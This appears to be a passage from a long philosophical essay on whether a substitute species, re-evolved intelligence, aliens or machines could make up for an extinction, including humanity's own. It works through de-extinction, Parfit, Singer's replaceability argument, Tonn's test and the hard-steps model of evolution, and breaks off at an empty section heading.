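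A reader named Lukas replied under Faria's post that a reason can exist and still be massively outweighed. He added that someone can regret an extinction without wanting to reverse it. This seems right, since a person can be sorry that a town pulled down its old church to build a hospital and still be glad of the hospital. Faria answered that she finds it odd to claim there is even a slight reason to save a harmful parasite for its own sake. She put the disagreement down to a clash of intuitions, which the lion example does not settle.

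The philosopher Ronald Sandler offers a way to avoid this clash. According to Wienhues and colleagues, he denies that species have value independently of anyone's attitudes, but he thinks some have final value because people value them for their own sake. If the islanders love the old bird in particular, the newcomer does not give them what they love. But if nobody had ever cared about the species, its extinction would not be this kind of loss. Rolston would find that unacceptable, because it leaves out most of the insects and plants he wants to protect.

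### Whether a lost species can return

Whether even the best substitute could be the lost species itself depends on what a species is. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, meaning a particular thing with a beginning and an end, like a river or a family, with animals as its parts. In their view, an animal belongs to a species because of its descent, not its features. If a pterodactyl evolved tomorrow from some other reptile, Hull would count it as a new species, even if it were identical to an extinct one in every feature.

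The older alternative is that a species is a kind, like gold. Anything with the right properties is gold, whatever its history. If all the gold in the universe disappeared and an exploding star later made more, gold would have returned. If species are kinds, an extinct species could likewise return.

Rolston describes a species as a line of descent and says that its name is a proper name, so his view is close to Ghiselin and Hull's, although he also uses the word "kind". On their view, every extinction is permanent, but permanence alone does not make an extinction bad, since each wave that breaks on a beach is also gone for good. To show that nothing can make up for the loss of the old bird, one must also show that its particular line of descent mattered and that another would not do as well.

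The two views differ on the Aldabra rail, which became flightless once before the flood and again after it. If the flightless rail is a kind, it may well have come back, though a few matching wing bones cannot prove that the birds had the same calls or colours. If it is a line of descent, the first flightless population ended in the flood and today's is a second one. Biologists often treat the Aldabra rail as a form of the white-throated rail, which also lives in Madagascar. In that case the species never went extinct, and Aldabra lost one of its branches.

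De-extinction is the attempt to bring back lost species with techniques such as selective breeding, cloning and genetic engineering. Wienhues and colleagues report that critics commonly call the result a copy. A clone grown from the extinct bird's frozen cells would be the hardest case for Ghiselin and Hull's view, because its DNA would come directly from the lost population. One could say that the line had continued in the frozen cells, or that it had broken when the last bird died.

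The dire wolf is an easier case. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences presented three pups as the first dire wolves in more than 10,000 years. Its scientists had taken cells from grey wolves, made 20 edits to their DNA using ancient dire wolf DNA as a guide, and made clones from the edited cells. The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the name by arguing that species can be defined by appearance. Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. Shapiro later described them as grey wolves with 20 edits.

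If a species is a line of descent, the pups are not dire wolves, because their ancestors were grey wolves. If a species is instead defined by its properties, whether the pups are dire wolves depends on which properties count. A large, pale animal may still differ from a dire wolf in most of its genes and in how it would hunt. The pups were also not ecological substitutes when the company announced them, because they lived in a fenced reserve where people looked after them. Rolston similarly complains that zoos keep a collection of individuals while cutting the species off from its habitat.

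Some supporters of de-extinction want an animal that will fill the lost species' ecological role, whatever its ancestry, rather than a recreation of the species itself. A genetically edited elephant that trampled snow and knocked down trees, as mammoths may have done, could be a good substitute without being a mammoth. Wienhues and colleagues observe that this aim answers much of the criticism about identity but also removes some of the idea's appeal. It does not address the concern for welfare, since the animals used in the experiments and those released into the wild may suffer.

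Genetic engineering might also end a species without any of its members dying early. In *Extinct and Alive* (2022), the philosopher Christopher Preston asks whether people could alter a group of organisms so much that we should call the original species extinct. If so, a species' own altered descendants could become its substitute.

The table assumes a perfect ecological substitute that is a different species from the one lost.

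| Why the loss is bad | Does the substitute satisfy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Mostly | It does the same ecological work, but may lack other uses |
| Welfare of individual animals | It depends | It cannot help the dead, and its own members may live better or worse lives |
| Diversity | Only if it is a new species | A species that already lived elsewhere adds nothing to the world's total |
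| Evolutionary history | No | New history may match the old in amount, but not in content |
| Natural origin | Only if people played no part | Human interference breaks the continuity that Elliot values |
| Final value of the species | No | It may be equally valuable, but it is not the species that was lost |

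## How a possible successor changes the loss from human extinction

A substitute can fill the island bird's entire ecological role without making up for all of the loss. In the case of human extinction, how much a successor would make up for depends largely on why the loss is so great. Many philosophers think most of the loss is the future that people would have had, and a successor might have a future in their place.

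### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) acknowledges that most people do not share his view of the two wars. They think the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent of people is greater than the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone.

Parfit is thinking of the time ahead. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because with eight billion people alive, the lesser war kills 7.92 billion and the greater war kills just 80 million more. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, he says, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the 80 million survivors of the lesser war rebuild, nearly all of human history may still be to come.

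Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which extinction would vastly reduce. Others see little value in that sum, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

In both cases, Parfit compares a long human future with nothing. He does not consider whether anyone else might live during the billion years. Suppose a new intelligent species evolved 50 million years after the greater war, lived as happily and in the same numbers as people would have, and lasted as long as the Earth stayed habitable. For a classical utilitarian, the new species would make up for about 95 per cent of the lost happiness. For someone who cared about the highest achievements, it might make up for even more of the loss,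 because it could still reach the same heights despite its late start. It might, for example, write plays as fine as those people would have written, though not the same ones.

If the replacement were perfect, the greater war would be worse than the lesser one only because of its additional 80 million deaths, so most people would be right after all about which of the two differences is larger.

Aliens could have the same effect. Suppose astronomers detected a civilisation near a neighbouring star. Two civilisations so close together would suggest that the galaxy contains many, and that one of them would eventually settle the planets that people might have settled. A utilitarian would then have reason to think human extinction less bad than it had seemed, although nothing about humans had changed.

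### The assumptions behind the argument

Spelled out, the argument that a successor would make up for human extinction needs four premises:

1. A given amount of value counts the same whoever has it.
2. If humanity died out, a successor would arise.
3. The successor would exist, or have its resources, only because humanity was gone.
4. It would do about as much good with those resources as humanity would have done.

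If all of these are true, the world loses little by humanity's being extinct, however terrible the process of dying out may be.

Most of the premises can be partly true. A 30 per cent chance of a successor makes up for part of the loss, and so does a successor that does half as well as people would have done. Aliens who would have settled half of our planets even if we had survived still replace us on the other half.

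By contrast, no discovery about evolution or astronomy could confirm the claim that value counts the same whoever has it. Anyone who thinks humanity has final value will reject this claim, at least in part. It also seems to treat living beings as interchangeable, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is acceptable, mostly when discussing farm animals.

### Singer on replaceable animals

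In 1896 the British essayist Leslie Stephen defended meat-eating by saying that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it farmers would breed no pigs. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that we can make up for killing an animal by creating another, as long as the new animal's life is as pleasant as the rest of the first animal's life would have been.

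Singer says that anyone who holds the total view must accept this argument in principle. He compares animals, on this view, to receptacles, where breaking one does not matter if its contents go into another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist apart from someone who feels it. He adds that the argument does not justify factory farms, where animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. The argument also applies to humans. If any happy life can replace another, perhaps we should replace nearly all human beings with a much larger number of small, happy animals.

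The main objection is that people are not replaceable. Someone who wants to finish her studies and bring up her children loses the chance to do so if she dies, and the birth of a stranger does not give it back. Singer agreed about self-aware beings but thought that animals with no desires about the future might be replaceable.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that a utilitarian could make this distinction. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to replace it do the same? Singer replied that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compared a new desire to a debit in an account, where satisfying the desire only brings the balance back to zero.

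McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that this reply fails. If satisfying a desire only cancels a debit, it is never positively good for anyone. Since everybody dies with some desires unsatisfied, it would then be better if none of us had been born. Singer saw this problem and added value that does not depend on preferences, such as that of happiness or love. But if that value can outweigh the unsatisfied desires in a new person's life, McMahan says, then enough of it in new lives can also outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living. People would then be replaceable, though it might take many new people to replace one.

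McMahan thinks the problem affects every form of utilitarianism that adds up value without regard to whose it is, whether it counts pleasures or satisfied preferences. He solves it by rejecting utilitarianism. He holds that there are strong moral constraints against killing people, and that we have a stronger reason to benefit an existing person than to create someone new who would have the same benefit.

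This is a strong objection to killing people to make room for a successor, but a much weaker one to the claim that a successor would make up for humanity no longer existing. The people who would have been born in the year 3000 have no desire to live that extinction could frustrate. If a successor comes into existence instead of them, nobody has killed and replaced them.

Singer discusses an example of Parfit's that is closer to this situation. If a woman conceives a child now, the child will have an untreatable defect, though a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without the defect. Most people think she should wait, even though waiting does not benefit the child she would otherwise have had. Singer uses the example to support replaceability. McMahan objects that it concerns a choice between two possible children, whereas replacing an animal means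 ending one life and starting another. That is a good objection in the case of the pig, but the example is more relevant to the world after extinction, which does raise a question about which possible beings will exist.

Some philosophers would say that neither population gives us a reason to do anything. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, we should consider only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The empty world after extinction is then no loss, as on the equivalence view. Singer thinks the prior existence view is inadequate. Suppose we keep burning fossil fuels, and life becomes much worse for several centuries. Our choice would also affect who meets and has children, so the people living then would not have existed if we had chosen otherwise. As long as their lives are worth living, the prior existence view cannot explain why our choice was wrong.

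Even on the total view, people alive now still count. Many of them want their grandchildren, their languages or their unfinished work to outlast them. Extinction would frustrate those desires, and another species flourishing on Earth would satisfy few of them.

### A formula for the loss

For anyone who accepts that value counts the same whoever has it, a short formula gives the size of the loss. Let *H* be the value that humanity's future would have if people survived. Then

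loss from being extinct = *H* × (1 − *a* × *r*)

Here *a*, the recovered share, is the fraction of the resources humanity would have used that others would use only because humanity is gone. It accounts for delay and for the chance that no successor arises. The relative value, *r*, is how much good others would do with a unit of resources, compared with humanity. The loss is all of *H* if nobody follows (*a* = 0), and zero if others take over everything at once and do equally well (*a* = *r* = 1).

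Suppose people would have stayed on Earth for a billion years, and that if they die out there is a 50 per cent chance that another intelligent species will evolve. If it does, it will take 200 million years to appear and then last for the remaining 800 million. On average, the recovered share of the billion years is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the new species would do half as much good as people in the same time, the possibility of a successor makes up for an average of 0.4 × 0.5, or a fifth, of the loss.

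The table sets this case beside two others, with *H* fixed at 1,000 units. All the numbers are invented.

| Successor | *a* | *r* | Loss from being extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new species on Earth, which may never evolve | 0.4 | 0.5 | 800 |
| Aliens who settle most of our space and do nearly as well | 0.8 | 0.9 | 280 |
| Machines that spread widely and cause much suffering | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1,450 |

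With the machines, the loss is greater than the whole value of humanity's future, because the universe ends up worse than if nobody had followed. If Torres's paperclip maker feels nothing, its *r* is 0, and the loss stays at 1,000 however much of space it fills. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that extraterrestrials, an uncontrolled artificial intelligence or a civilisation descended from other animals would settle space with worse results than people would. A successor could also be better than us. If the aliens did one and a half times as much good with each unit of resources as people would, *a* × *r* would be 1.2, and the loss would become a gain of 200.

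Some pro-extinctionists think *H* is negative. On their view, the formula gives a gain from extinction, and a successor much like us would cancel part of that gain.

If *a* and *r* are estimated separately and then multiplied, *r* has to be averaged over the resources that successors would use, not over the kinds of successor. Suppose two successors are equally likely. One would take over all the resources and create nothing of value, and the other would take over a tenth of them and do as well with that share as people would. There is an even chance of recovering nothing and an even chance of recovering a tenth, so on average the successor makes up for a twentieth of the loss. Multiplying the average recovered share, 0.55, by the plain average of the relative values, 0.5, would wrongly give more than a quarter.

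The harm of going extinct is separate. Suppose it is 20 units in each case, which covers the suffering and lost years of everyone alive at the time. *H* then includes only what would have come after them, so that we don't count any lost year twice. The total losses are then 820, 300 and 1,470. An equivalence theorist would leave out the formula and put the loss at 20 in each case.

### Tonn's test

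In *Futures sustainability*, the political scientist Bruce Tonn (2007) considers whether life from Earth would have a better chance of lasting if humans went extinct and another intelligent species replaced us. He knows that some people are so disgusted by the damage humans do to other species that they think we deserve to go extinct. The Sun will eventually destroy the planet, so life from Earth can last only if some of it finds a home outside the solar system, and Tonn thinks this will take intelligence.

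His test uses three probabilities:

- *h* is the chance that humanity avoids extinction and settles a new home.
- *e* is the chance that new intelligent life evolves if humanity dies out.
- *s* is the chance that this new species succeeds, if it evolves.

Tonn says extinction is the better bet only if *e* × *s* is greater than *h*. He counts our own descendants as human, whether they evolve naturally or through engineering, so the new species would have to come from another branch of life.

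Tonn thinks the condition is very hard to meet. If new intelligent life is less likely to evolve than humanity is to succeed, *e* is smaller than *h*, and multiplying *e* by *s* cannot make it larger. If *e* is greater than *h*, the new species would still need a good chance of success. It might be wiser than people, but he sees no reason to expect this, since it could equally well be worse. If its chance of success is the same as ours, *e* × *s* is smaller than *h* whenever *e* is less than 1.

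Someone pessimistic enough about humanity could still find that the test favours extinction. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of success if it survives. If it dies out, new intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of evolving, and the new species would then have a 30 per cent chance of success. The overall chance of success is 15 per cent with extinction and 10 per cent with survival.

But this comparison leaves something out. If humanity survives for now and fails later, another species may still evolve after that. Tonn's test credits extinction with the new species' chance of success, but gives survival no credit for the same chance after a later failure. If a later failure leaves *e* and *s* as they were, the chance that somebody succeeds is

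- with survival now: *h* + (1 − *h*) × *es*
- with extinction now: *es*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *h* × (1 − *es*). Neither factor can be negative, so extinction cannot improve the chance of success. In the gloomy example, the chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 23.5 per cent, with survival and 15 per cent with extinction.

The correction matters even when Tonn's test favours survival. If all three probabilities are 0.5, his test compares 0.5 with 0.25, a difference of 0.25. With the second chance included, survival gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the loss from extinction is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375.

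This agrees with the earlier formula. If any lasting success is worth one unit, humanity's future is worth *h*, which is 0.5 here. Extinction gives another species a 0.25 chance of success, but half of that chance would have existed anyway, because humanity had an even chance of failing. Only the other 0.125 is a counterfactual replacement. It offsets a quarter of humanity's 0.5, leaving a loss of three quarters, or 0.375.

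All this assumes that a later human extinction would leave a successor the same chances as an early one, which Tonn gives reasons to doubt. He says that if people cannot change their behaviour, it would be better for life on Earth if they went extinct sooner, to open the way for a new intelligent species. Before dying out, people might destroy much more of the living world, and might use up concentrated fuels that a later civilisation would need. Tonn estimates that new intelligence would have at most a few billion years to evolve, and perhaps only several hundred million, so a delay of another 10,000 years would itself hardly matter.

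Survival can offer a better overall chance of success even if a successor would have worse prospects after a later human failure than after extinction now. In the gloomy example, extinction now gives a 15 per cent chance of success. If a later human failure left only a 6 per cent chance, survival would give 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06, or 15.4 per cent, which is slightly better. Extinction gives the better chance only if people have poor prospects and are also likely to ruin the planet for a successor. If the later failure left no chance, Tonn's original comparison would be correct.

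His test also treats every success as equally good. A cruel species that spread to other stars would count as much as a kind one, so the test measures life's chance of lasting, not how much good the future would hold.

### When a successor is likely

William MacAskill points out that the loss would be large even with a 90 per cent chance of a successor that did as well as people, because so much is at stake. In the formula, if *a* is 0.9 and *r* is 1, the loss is a tenth of *H*.

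In a steady population of eight billion people who each live for 80 years, about 100 million people are born each year. Over Parfit's billion years, that would make 100 million billion lives. A tenth of that is more than a million times the number of people alive today.

Parfit's ranking of his two differences is therefore hard to overturn. The lesser war kills 7.84 billion more people than the greater war adds to the toll. If each of those deaths counts as the loss of a whole life, the loss from being extinct must be less than 7.84 billion lives for most people's ranking to be right. A successor would have to make up for all but about one part in 13 million of the human future, and a species that took even a thousand years to appear would have missed too much of it.

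The result is less extreme if the human future would have been short. With another 10,000 years at the same population, *H* is a trillion lives, and a tenth of that is 100 billion, about twelve times the number of people now living. Parfit's ranking would then reverse only if the successor made up for more than 99 per cent of the loss. People who give less weight to each extra life as the total grows, or who doubt that the survivors of the lesser war would rebuild, could reverse the ranking even if the successor made up for less.

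## Whether another technological species would evolve on Earth

A successor species could make up for any of the loss only if one appeared. Until a few centuries ago, most people who considered the matter would have expected one. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) that ancient philosophers believed nature in time restores whatever it loses. The American historian Arthur Lovejoy later gave the name "principle of plenitude" to the underlying assumption that whatever can exist will exist at some time. On this view, if humanity died out, it or something just as good would eventually return.

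People kept this belief even after they learned that species die out. Moynihan writes that the seventeenth-century English scientist Robert Hooke accepted that earthquakes had wiped out whole species, but also imagined a learned people who had lived before an earlier catastrophe. The geologist Charles Lyell thought that the iguanodon, a dinosaur, might one day reappear in the woods. People became less confident in the belief as they stopped assuming that the universe must preserve what is valuable and came to see each species as the product of a particular history. By the late 1850s Lyell conceded in his private notebooks that the same law of extinction must apply to people and animals, though he still expected "more intellectual beings" to come after us.

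The old belief is partly right, because an event that has the same small chance of happening every year will almost certainly happen, given unlimited time. But the Earth will not stay habitable forever, as the French naturalist Buffon argued in 1778 after experiments to estimate how long it would. The chance that another species capable of building cities and machines will evolve therefore depends on how long evolution would need to produce one, compared with how long it has left.

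### Why intelligence might evolve again

Humans evolved about four billion years after the first cells, but a successor would not have to start from the beginning. Much of that time passed before there were complex cells, animals, or enough oxygen to breathe, and most catastrophes that could kill every human would leave all of these in place. After the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs, mammals took only 66 million years to evolve from small, shrew-like survivors into humans.

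Unrelated lineages often evolve similar solutions to the same problem, which biologists call convergence. Image-forming eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris believes that human-level intelligence is another such solution and might well appear again, according to a Big Think article on re-evolution.

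Many of the ingredients of human intelligence have appeared more than once. Crows use tools, and primates and other animals can open puzzle boxes. Wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. The octopus is an especially good example because its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm, so its intelligence must have evolved separately from ours. Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study that found some precursor in other animals for every higher mental ability in humans.

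Humans may also be the reason that no other technological species exists. A lineage can succeed so well that no other can follow it. Modern humans may have done this to the Neanderthals, although researchers dispute it. Bell, in *Who Might Replace Us?*, reports a similar speculation by the journalist Alan Weisman, who wonders whether baboons have stayed as they are because our ancestors left the forest first. He suggests that if people were gone, baboons might spread into our niche and develop larger brains. Chimpanzees, which already have larger brains than baboons, seem at least as well placed. Either newcomer would be a counterfactual replacement.

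### Why it might not

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the "tape of life" from an early point. He thought chance events would send evolution down a different path each time, and that anything like human intelligence would almost never evolve again. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued for the same conclusion, estimating that the Earth has had about 50 billion species, only one of which evolved this kind of intelligence (cited in Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*).

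The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be a great many routes to intelligence, so evolution could be likely to take one of them even if each is very unlikely. Another weakness of Mayr's count is that the first technological species on any planet will find that it is the only one so far, whether such species are common or rare. The long wait before the first one appeared is better evidence of how likely they are to evolve.

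A stronger reason for doubt is that the known cases of convergence involve only parts of human intelligence, and technology may need all the parts together. Some crows shape hooks, for example, but they don't pass on designs that later crows improve for a thousand generations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the possibility that language required a specific combination of traits, each useless without the others. If there were 20 such traits, and each had a 50% chance of being present, the chance of having all 20 at once would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But if each trait was useful by itself, natural selection could have added them one at a time, as it did with the parts of the eye, and the calculation would not apply. Linguists and biologists still disagree about which happened.

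Toby Ord told Big Think that re-evolution offers some safety net, but that the chance is much smaller than people imagine. The article still calls the return of intelligence an overwhelmingly safe bet, but gives no calculation to support this.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to get at the odds indirectly. He noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. This is odd, because the Sun's lifetime depends on its nuclear fuel, which has nothing to do with how fast animals evolve. Carter considered three possibilities for the time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers:

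- If it needs much less time than the Sun provides, say 100 million years, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it needs about as long as the Sun lasts, two unrelated timescales happen to match, which he thought unlikely.
- If it needs far longer, most planets never produce observers. The few that do must produce them before their star fails, and will often do so late.

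Carter preferred the last explanation. He proposed that intelligence typically takes so long to evolve because it requires a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

Suppose that *n* hard steps all happen within a habitable period of length *L*, and that each has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete. On average, the last step then comes at *nL*/(*n* + 1), leaving *L*/(*n* + 1) of habitable time. With one step, observers appear halfway through on average, which matched Carter's figures. Climate scientists have since concluded that the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out. If *L* is about 5.7 billion years, people appeared four-fifths of the way through, and four steps fit best. Carter later preferred five or six, and in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*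 (2007) the sixth is our own emergence.

Whether a second technological species would evolve depends less on the number of steps than on whether the last one was hard, because life would not have to originate again if a pandemic killed all humans. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps, and all eight include the origin of *Homo sapiens* or of comparable intelligence. The lists come only from people who already used the hard-steps model, but they show that its proponents don't usually place all the hard steps in the remote past.

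### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that humans evolved does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose there are two galaxies, each with a billion Earth-like planets. In one, a technological species evolves on nine planets out of ten, and in the other, on only one planet. In either galaxy, everyone who asks about the odds lives on a planet where such a species evolved, so an observer who knows only that this happened on her own planet cannot tell which galaxy she is in.

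If an evolutionary step happened late, that is evidence that it was not easy, but the date hardly helps to distinguish a difficult step from a nearly impossible one. Suppose a single step must happen within a habitable period of 5.5 billion years. If its mean waiting time is 100 million years, it will practically always happen in the first half of the period. If the mean is 10 billion years, 43 per cent of the cases in which it happens in time fall in the second half, and if the mean is 1,000 billion years, 50 per cent do.

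### The chance of one more step

Suppose a catastrophe kills everyone but leaves other life much as it is, so that evolution needs to repeat only the last step. If the step has a mean waiting time *T* and the Earth stays habitable for a further time *w*, then

chance of a new technological species = 1 − exp(−*w*/*T*)

With *T* at 10 billion years and *w* at one billion, the chance is about 10 per cent. The table gives other combinations.

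| Mean waiting time *T* | 0.5 billion years left | 1 billion years left | 1.5 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion years | 99% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 billion years | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 10 billion years | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

A hard step is one whose mean waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period, currently estimated at about 5.5 billion years. In the billion years that remain, the chance of a given hard step happening again is less than 17 per cent. Anyone who thinks a second technological species would probably evolve must therefore deny that the step from other animals to people was hard in this sense.

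The formula assumes a constant chance per year. If several lineages are already close to human abilities, the chance may be higher now than it was for most of the past, and an average over the past would underestimate it.

### Whether there are any hard steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the waiting times from the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They used Bayesian statistics, which assign probabilities to possible values and then adjust them using the data. Because they did not know even the rough size of the waiting times, they started by treating every tenfold range as equally likely, between the few minutes that fast-growing bacteria take to divide and immense spans of time. They also corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all four transitions happened in time.

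"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" reports that the expected waiting times for the transitions that led to intelligent life probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Evidence that a transition happened more than once, or much earlier than the fossils suggest, could overturn this conclusion, as could an explanation for the long delays that doesn't rely on rare chance events.

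The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Suppose, for simplicity, that the dates rule out every waiting time below one billion years and cannot distinguish between longer ones. If the range stops at 100 billion years, it contains two equally likely tenfold ranges above one billion, and the chance that the true value exceeds 10 billion is a half. If it extends to 10 billion billion years, it contains ten of them, and the chance is nine in ten. The extra confidence comes entirely from the choice of range. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) reports the same difficulty in earlier work by David Spiegel and Edwin Turner on the origin of life, where the history of a single planet is compatible with both near-certain and astronomically improbable origins.

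Mills and colleagues reviewed the geological and biological evidence on five popular candidates for hard steps and argued that perhaps none of them was improbable. A transition may seem to have happened only once because the first lineage to make it kept others from doing so, or because other lineages that made it died out without leaving recognisable fossils.

Their best example of how evidence could be lost is an amoeba called *Paulinella*. The ancestors of plants and algae gained the ability to use sunlight by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did much the same independently, about 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three species of *Paulinella* that use sunlight. If these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would suspect a second case.

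Mills and colleagues suggest that people evolved late because Earth could not have supported them much sooner. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere reached such levels permanently only about 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's argument and do not claim to have refuted it.

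In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson (2025) accepts that the planet caused long delays and adds them to Carter's model. With delays totalling 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. But he still counts the origin of people as an unlikely step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

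The most important objection to hoping for a successor is that a shortage of oxygen can explain why no technological species evolved a billion years ago, but not why none evolved 200 million years ago. If the mean waiting time had been 50 million years once there was enough oxygen, the chance of going 400 million years without such a species would have been exp(−8), or about one in 3,000. The objection is weaker if the final step could not begin until mammals had spread and diversified after the dinosaurs. The wait would then be only 66 million years, and with the same mean, a wait at least that long would have a 27 per cent chance.

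Mills and colleagues point out that traces of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago might be very hard to recognise today, but this is no reason to think that there was one.

Telescopes may settle part of the dispute. If many Earth-like planets turn out to have oxygen produced by life, the early steps cannot be very hard. But trees and algae can produce that oxygen, so even if such planets were common throughout the galaxy, we would learn little about how likely a technological species is to evolve on them.

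### How long the Earth will stay habitable

The Sun is slowly growing brighter, which warms the Earth and makes rocks weather faster. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, so plants may eventually have too little to survive, unless the heat kills them first.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect complex life to become impossible in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives 1.3 billion years as an upper limit for all life on Earth. Mills and colleagues cite models in which land plants survive for another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Ord told Big Think that complex life probably has only about 500 million years before it gets too hot. The lowest estimate, about 100 million years, comes from *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) and is far outside the usual range.

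The estimates differ partly because they concern different organisms. Bacteria can survive heat that would kill any tree, and some trees might outlast large animals. They also differ because scientists are unsure how quickly weathering will remove carbon dioxide and whether starvation or heat will come first.

Earth could become unsuitable for a technological species before it becomes unsuitable for plants. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen to decline in the distant future, and open fires need much more oxygen than many animals do. Forests and the animals that hunt in them might therefore survive for a long time after it becomes impossible to smelt iron.

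The uncertainty about how much time is left matters less than the uncertainty about waiting times. If *T* is 10 billion years, the chance of a successor is about 5 per cent with 500 million years left and 17 per cent with 1.9 billion. With a billion years left, the chance is 63 per cent if *T* is one billion years and 1 per cent if *T* is 100 billion.

### What a successor would need besides intelligence

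*If humans go extinct what smart animals might evolve to rule the world* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) cites research that dexterous hands help make humans unusually good at building. A trunk, beak or tentacles might work instead, but habitat also matters. An octopus can handle objects very well, but it cannot light a fire under water, and without fire it would have great difficulty making metal or pottery.

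A technological species would also need to learn from others of its kind. Human technology is the work of many generations, each starting with what the last one knew. Most octopuses live only a few years, and the mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so they have little opportunity to teach others. Even with language and a long childhood, *Homo sapiens* existed for about 290,000 years before anyone farmed. That is a very short time geologically, but it shows that a capable brain does not immediately lead to cities. Around 1930 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane observed that if civilisation collapsed and people survived, advanced civilisation might not return.

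A more practical difficulty is that people have already mined much of the richest and most accessible metal ore and coal. But use does not destroy metal, and ruined cities would contain plenty of it for a while. Weisman imagines a later species digging up our cutlery and advancing faster because it found ready-made tools. That could happen if the species arrived within thousands of years. After tens of millions of years, most of the cutlery would have corroded, though geological processes would have formed some new ores.

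Fuel might be scarcer for an early successor. New coal takes millions of years to form, so the species would have only what we left. It could smelt iron with charcoal, as people did for most of the history of ironworking, and use wind and running water for power. It is unclear whether these would be enough to industrialise, because the only industrial revolution so far relied heavily on coal.

### What the catastrophe leaves alive

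A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the best conditions for a technological successor. Chimpanzees have hands, use tools and learn from one another, and they share an ancestor with us that lived only several million years ago. If they died too, monkeys would remain. But the chimpanzees' line has had as long as ours since the two separated, and it has not produced technology that each generation builds on. Either our ancestors were lucky to develop such technology, or their presence kept the chimpanzees' line from doing so.

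A large asteroid impact would be much worse for our close relatives. The one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out about three-quarters of all species. Few if any large land animals survived, while small animals with a varied diet did better, especially if they could shelter underground or in water. After a similar impact, another technological species might have to evolve from a small animal such as a rat.

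The delay alone would make little difference. If evolution needed another 66 million years to produce animals like apes, and a billion years were left at the start, the chance with *T* at 10 billion years would fall only from 9.5 to 8.9 per cent. The loss is much greater if the catastrophe destroys something that was itself hard to evolve. With two hard steps to repeat, each with a mean waiting time of 10 billion years, the chance is

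1 − exp(−*w*/*T*) × (1 + *w*/*T*)

or about 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the chance with one step. A disaster that left only bacteria would probably be in this class, since complex cells are a leading candidate for a hard step. An artificial intelligence that killed everyone and kept control of the planet might leave no chance at all, however many animals it spared.

Catastrophes can sometimes help unlikely evolutionary transitions occur. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, suggest that a lineage that evolves quickly but is an evolutionary dead end can occupy a niche and compete with a rarer, slower lineage that could evolve further. A disaster that removes the dead-end lineage gives the slower one a chance, much as the dinosaurs' extinction did for mammals.

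### Whether intelligent species last

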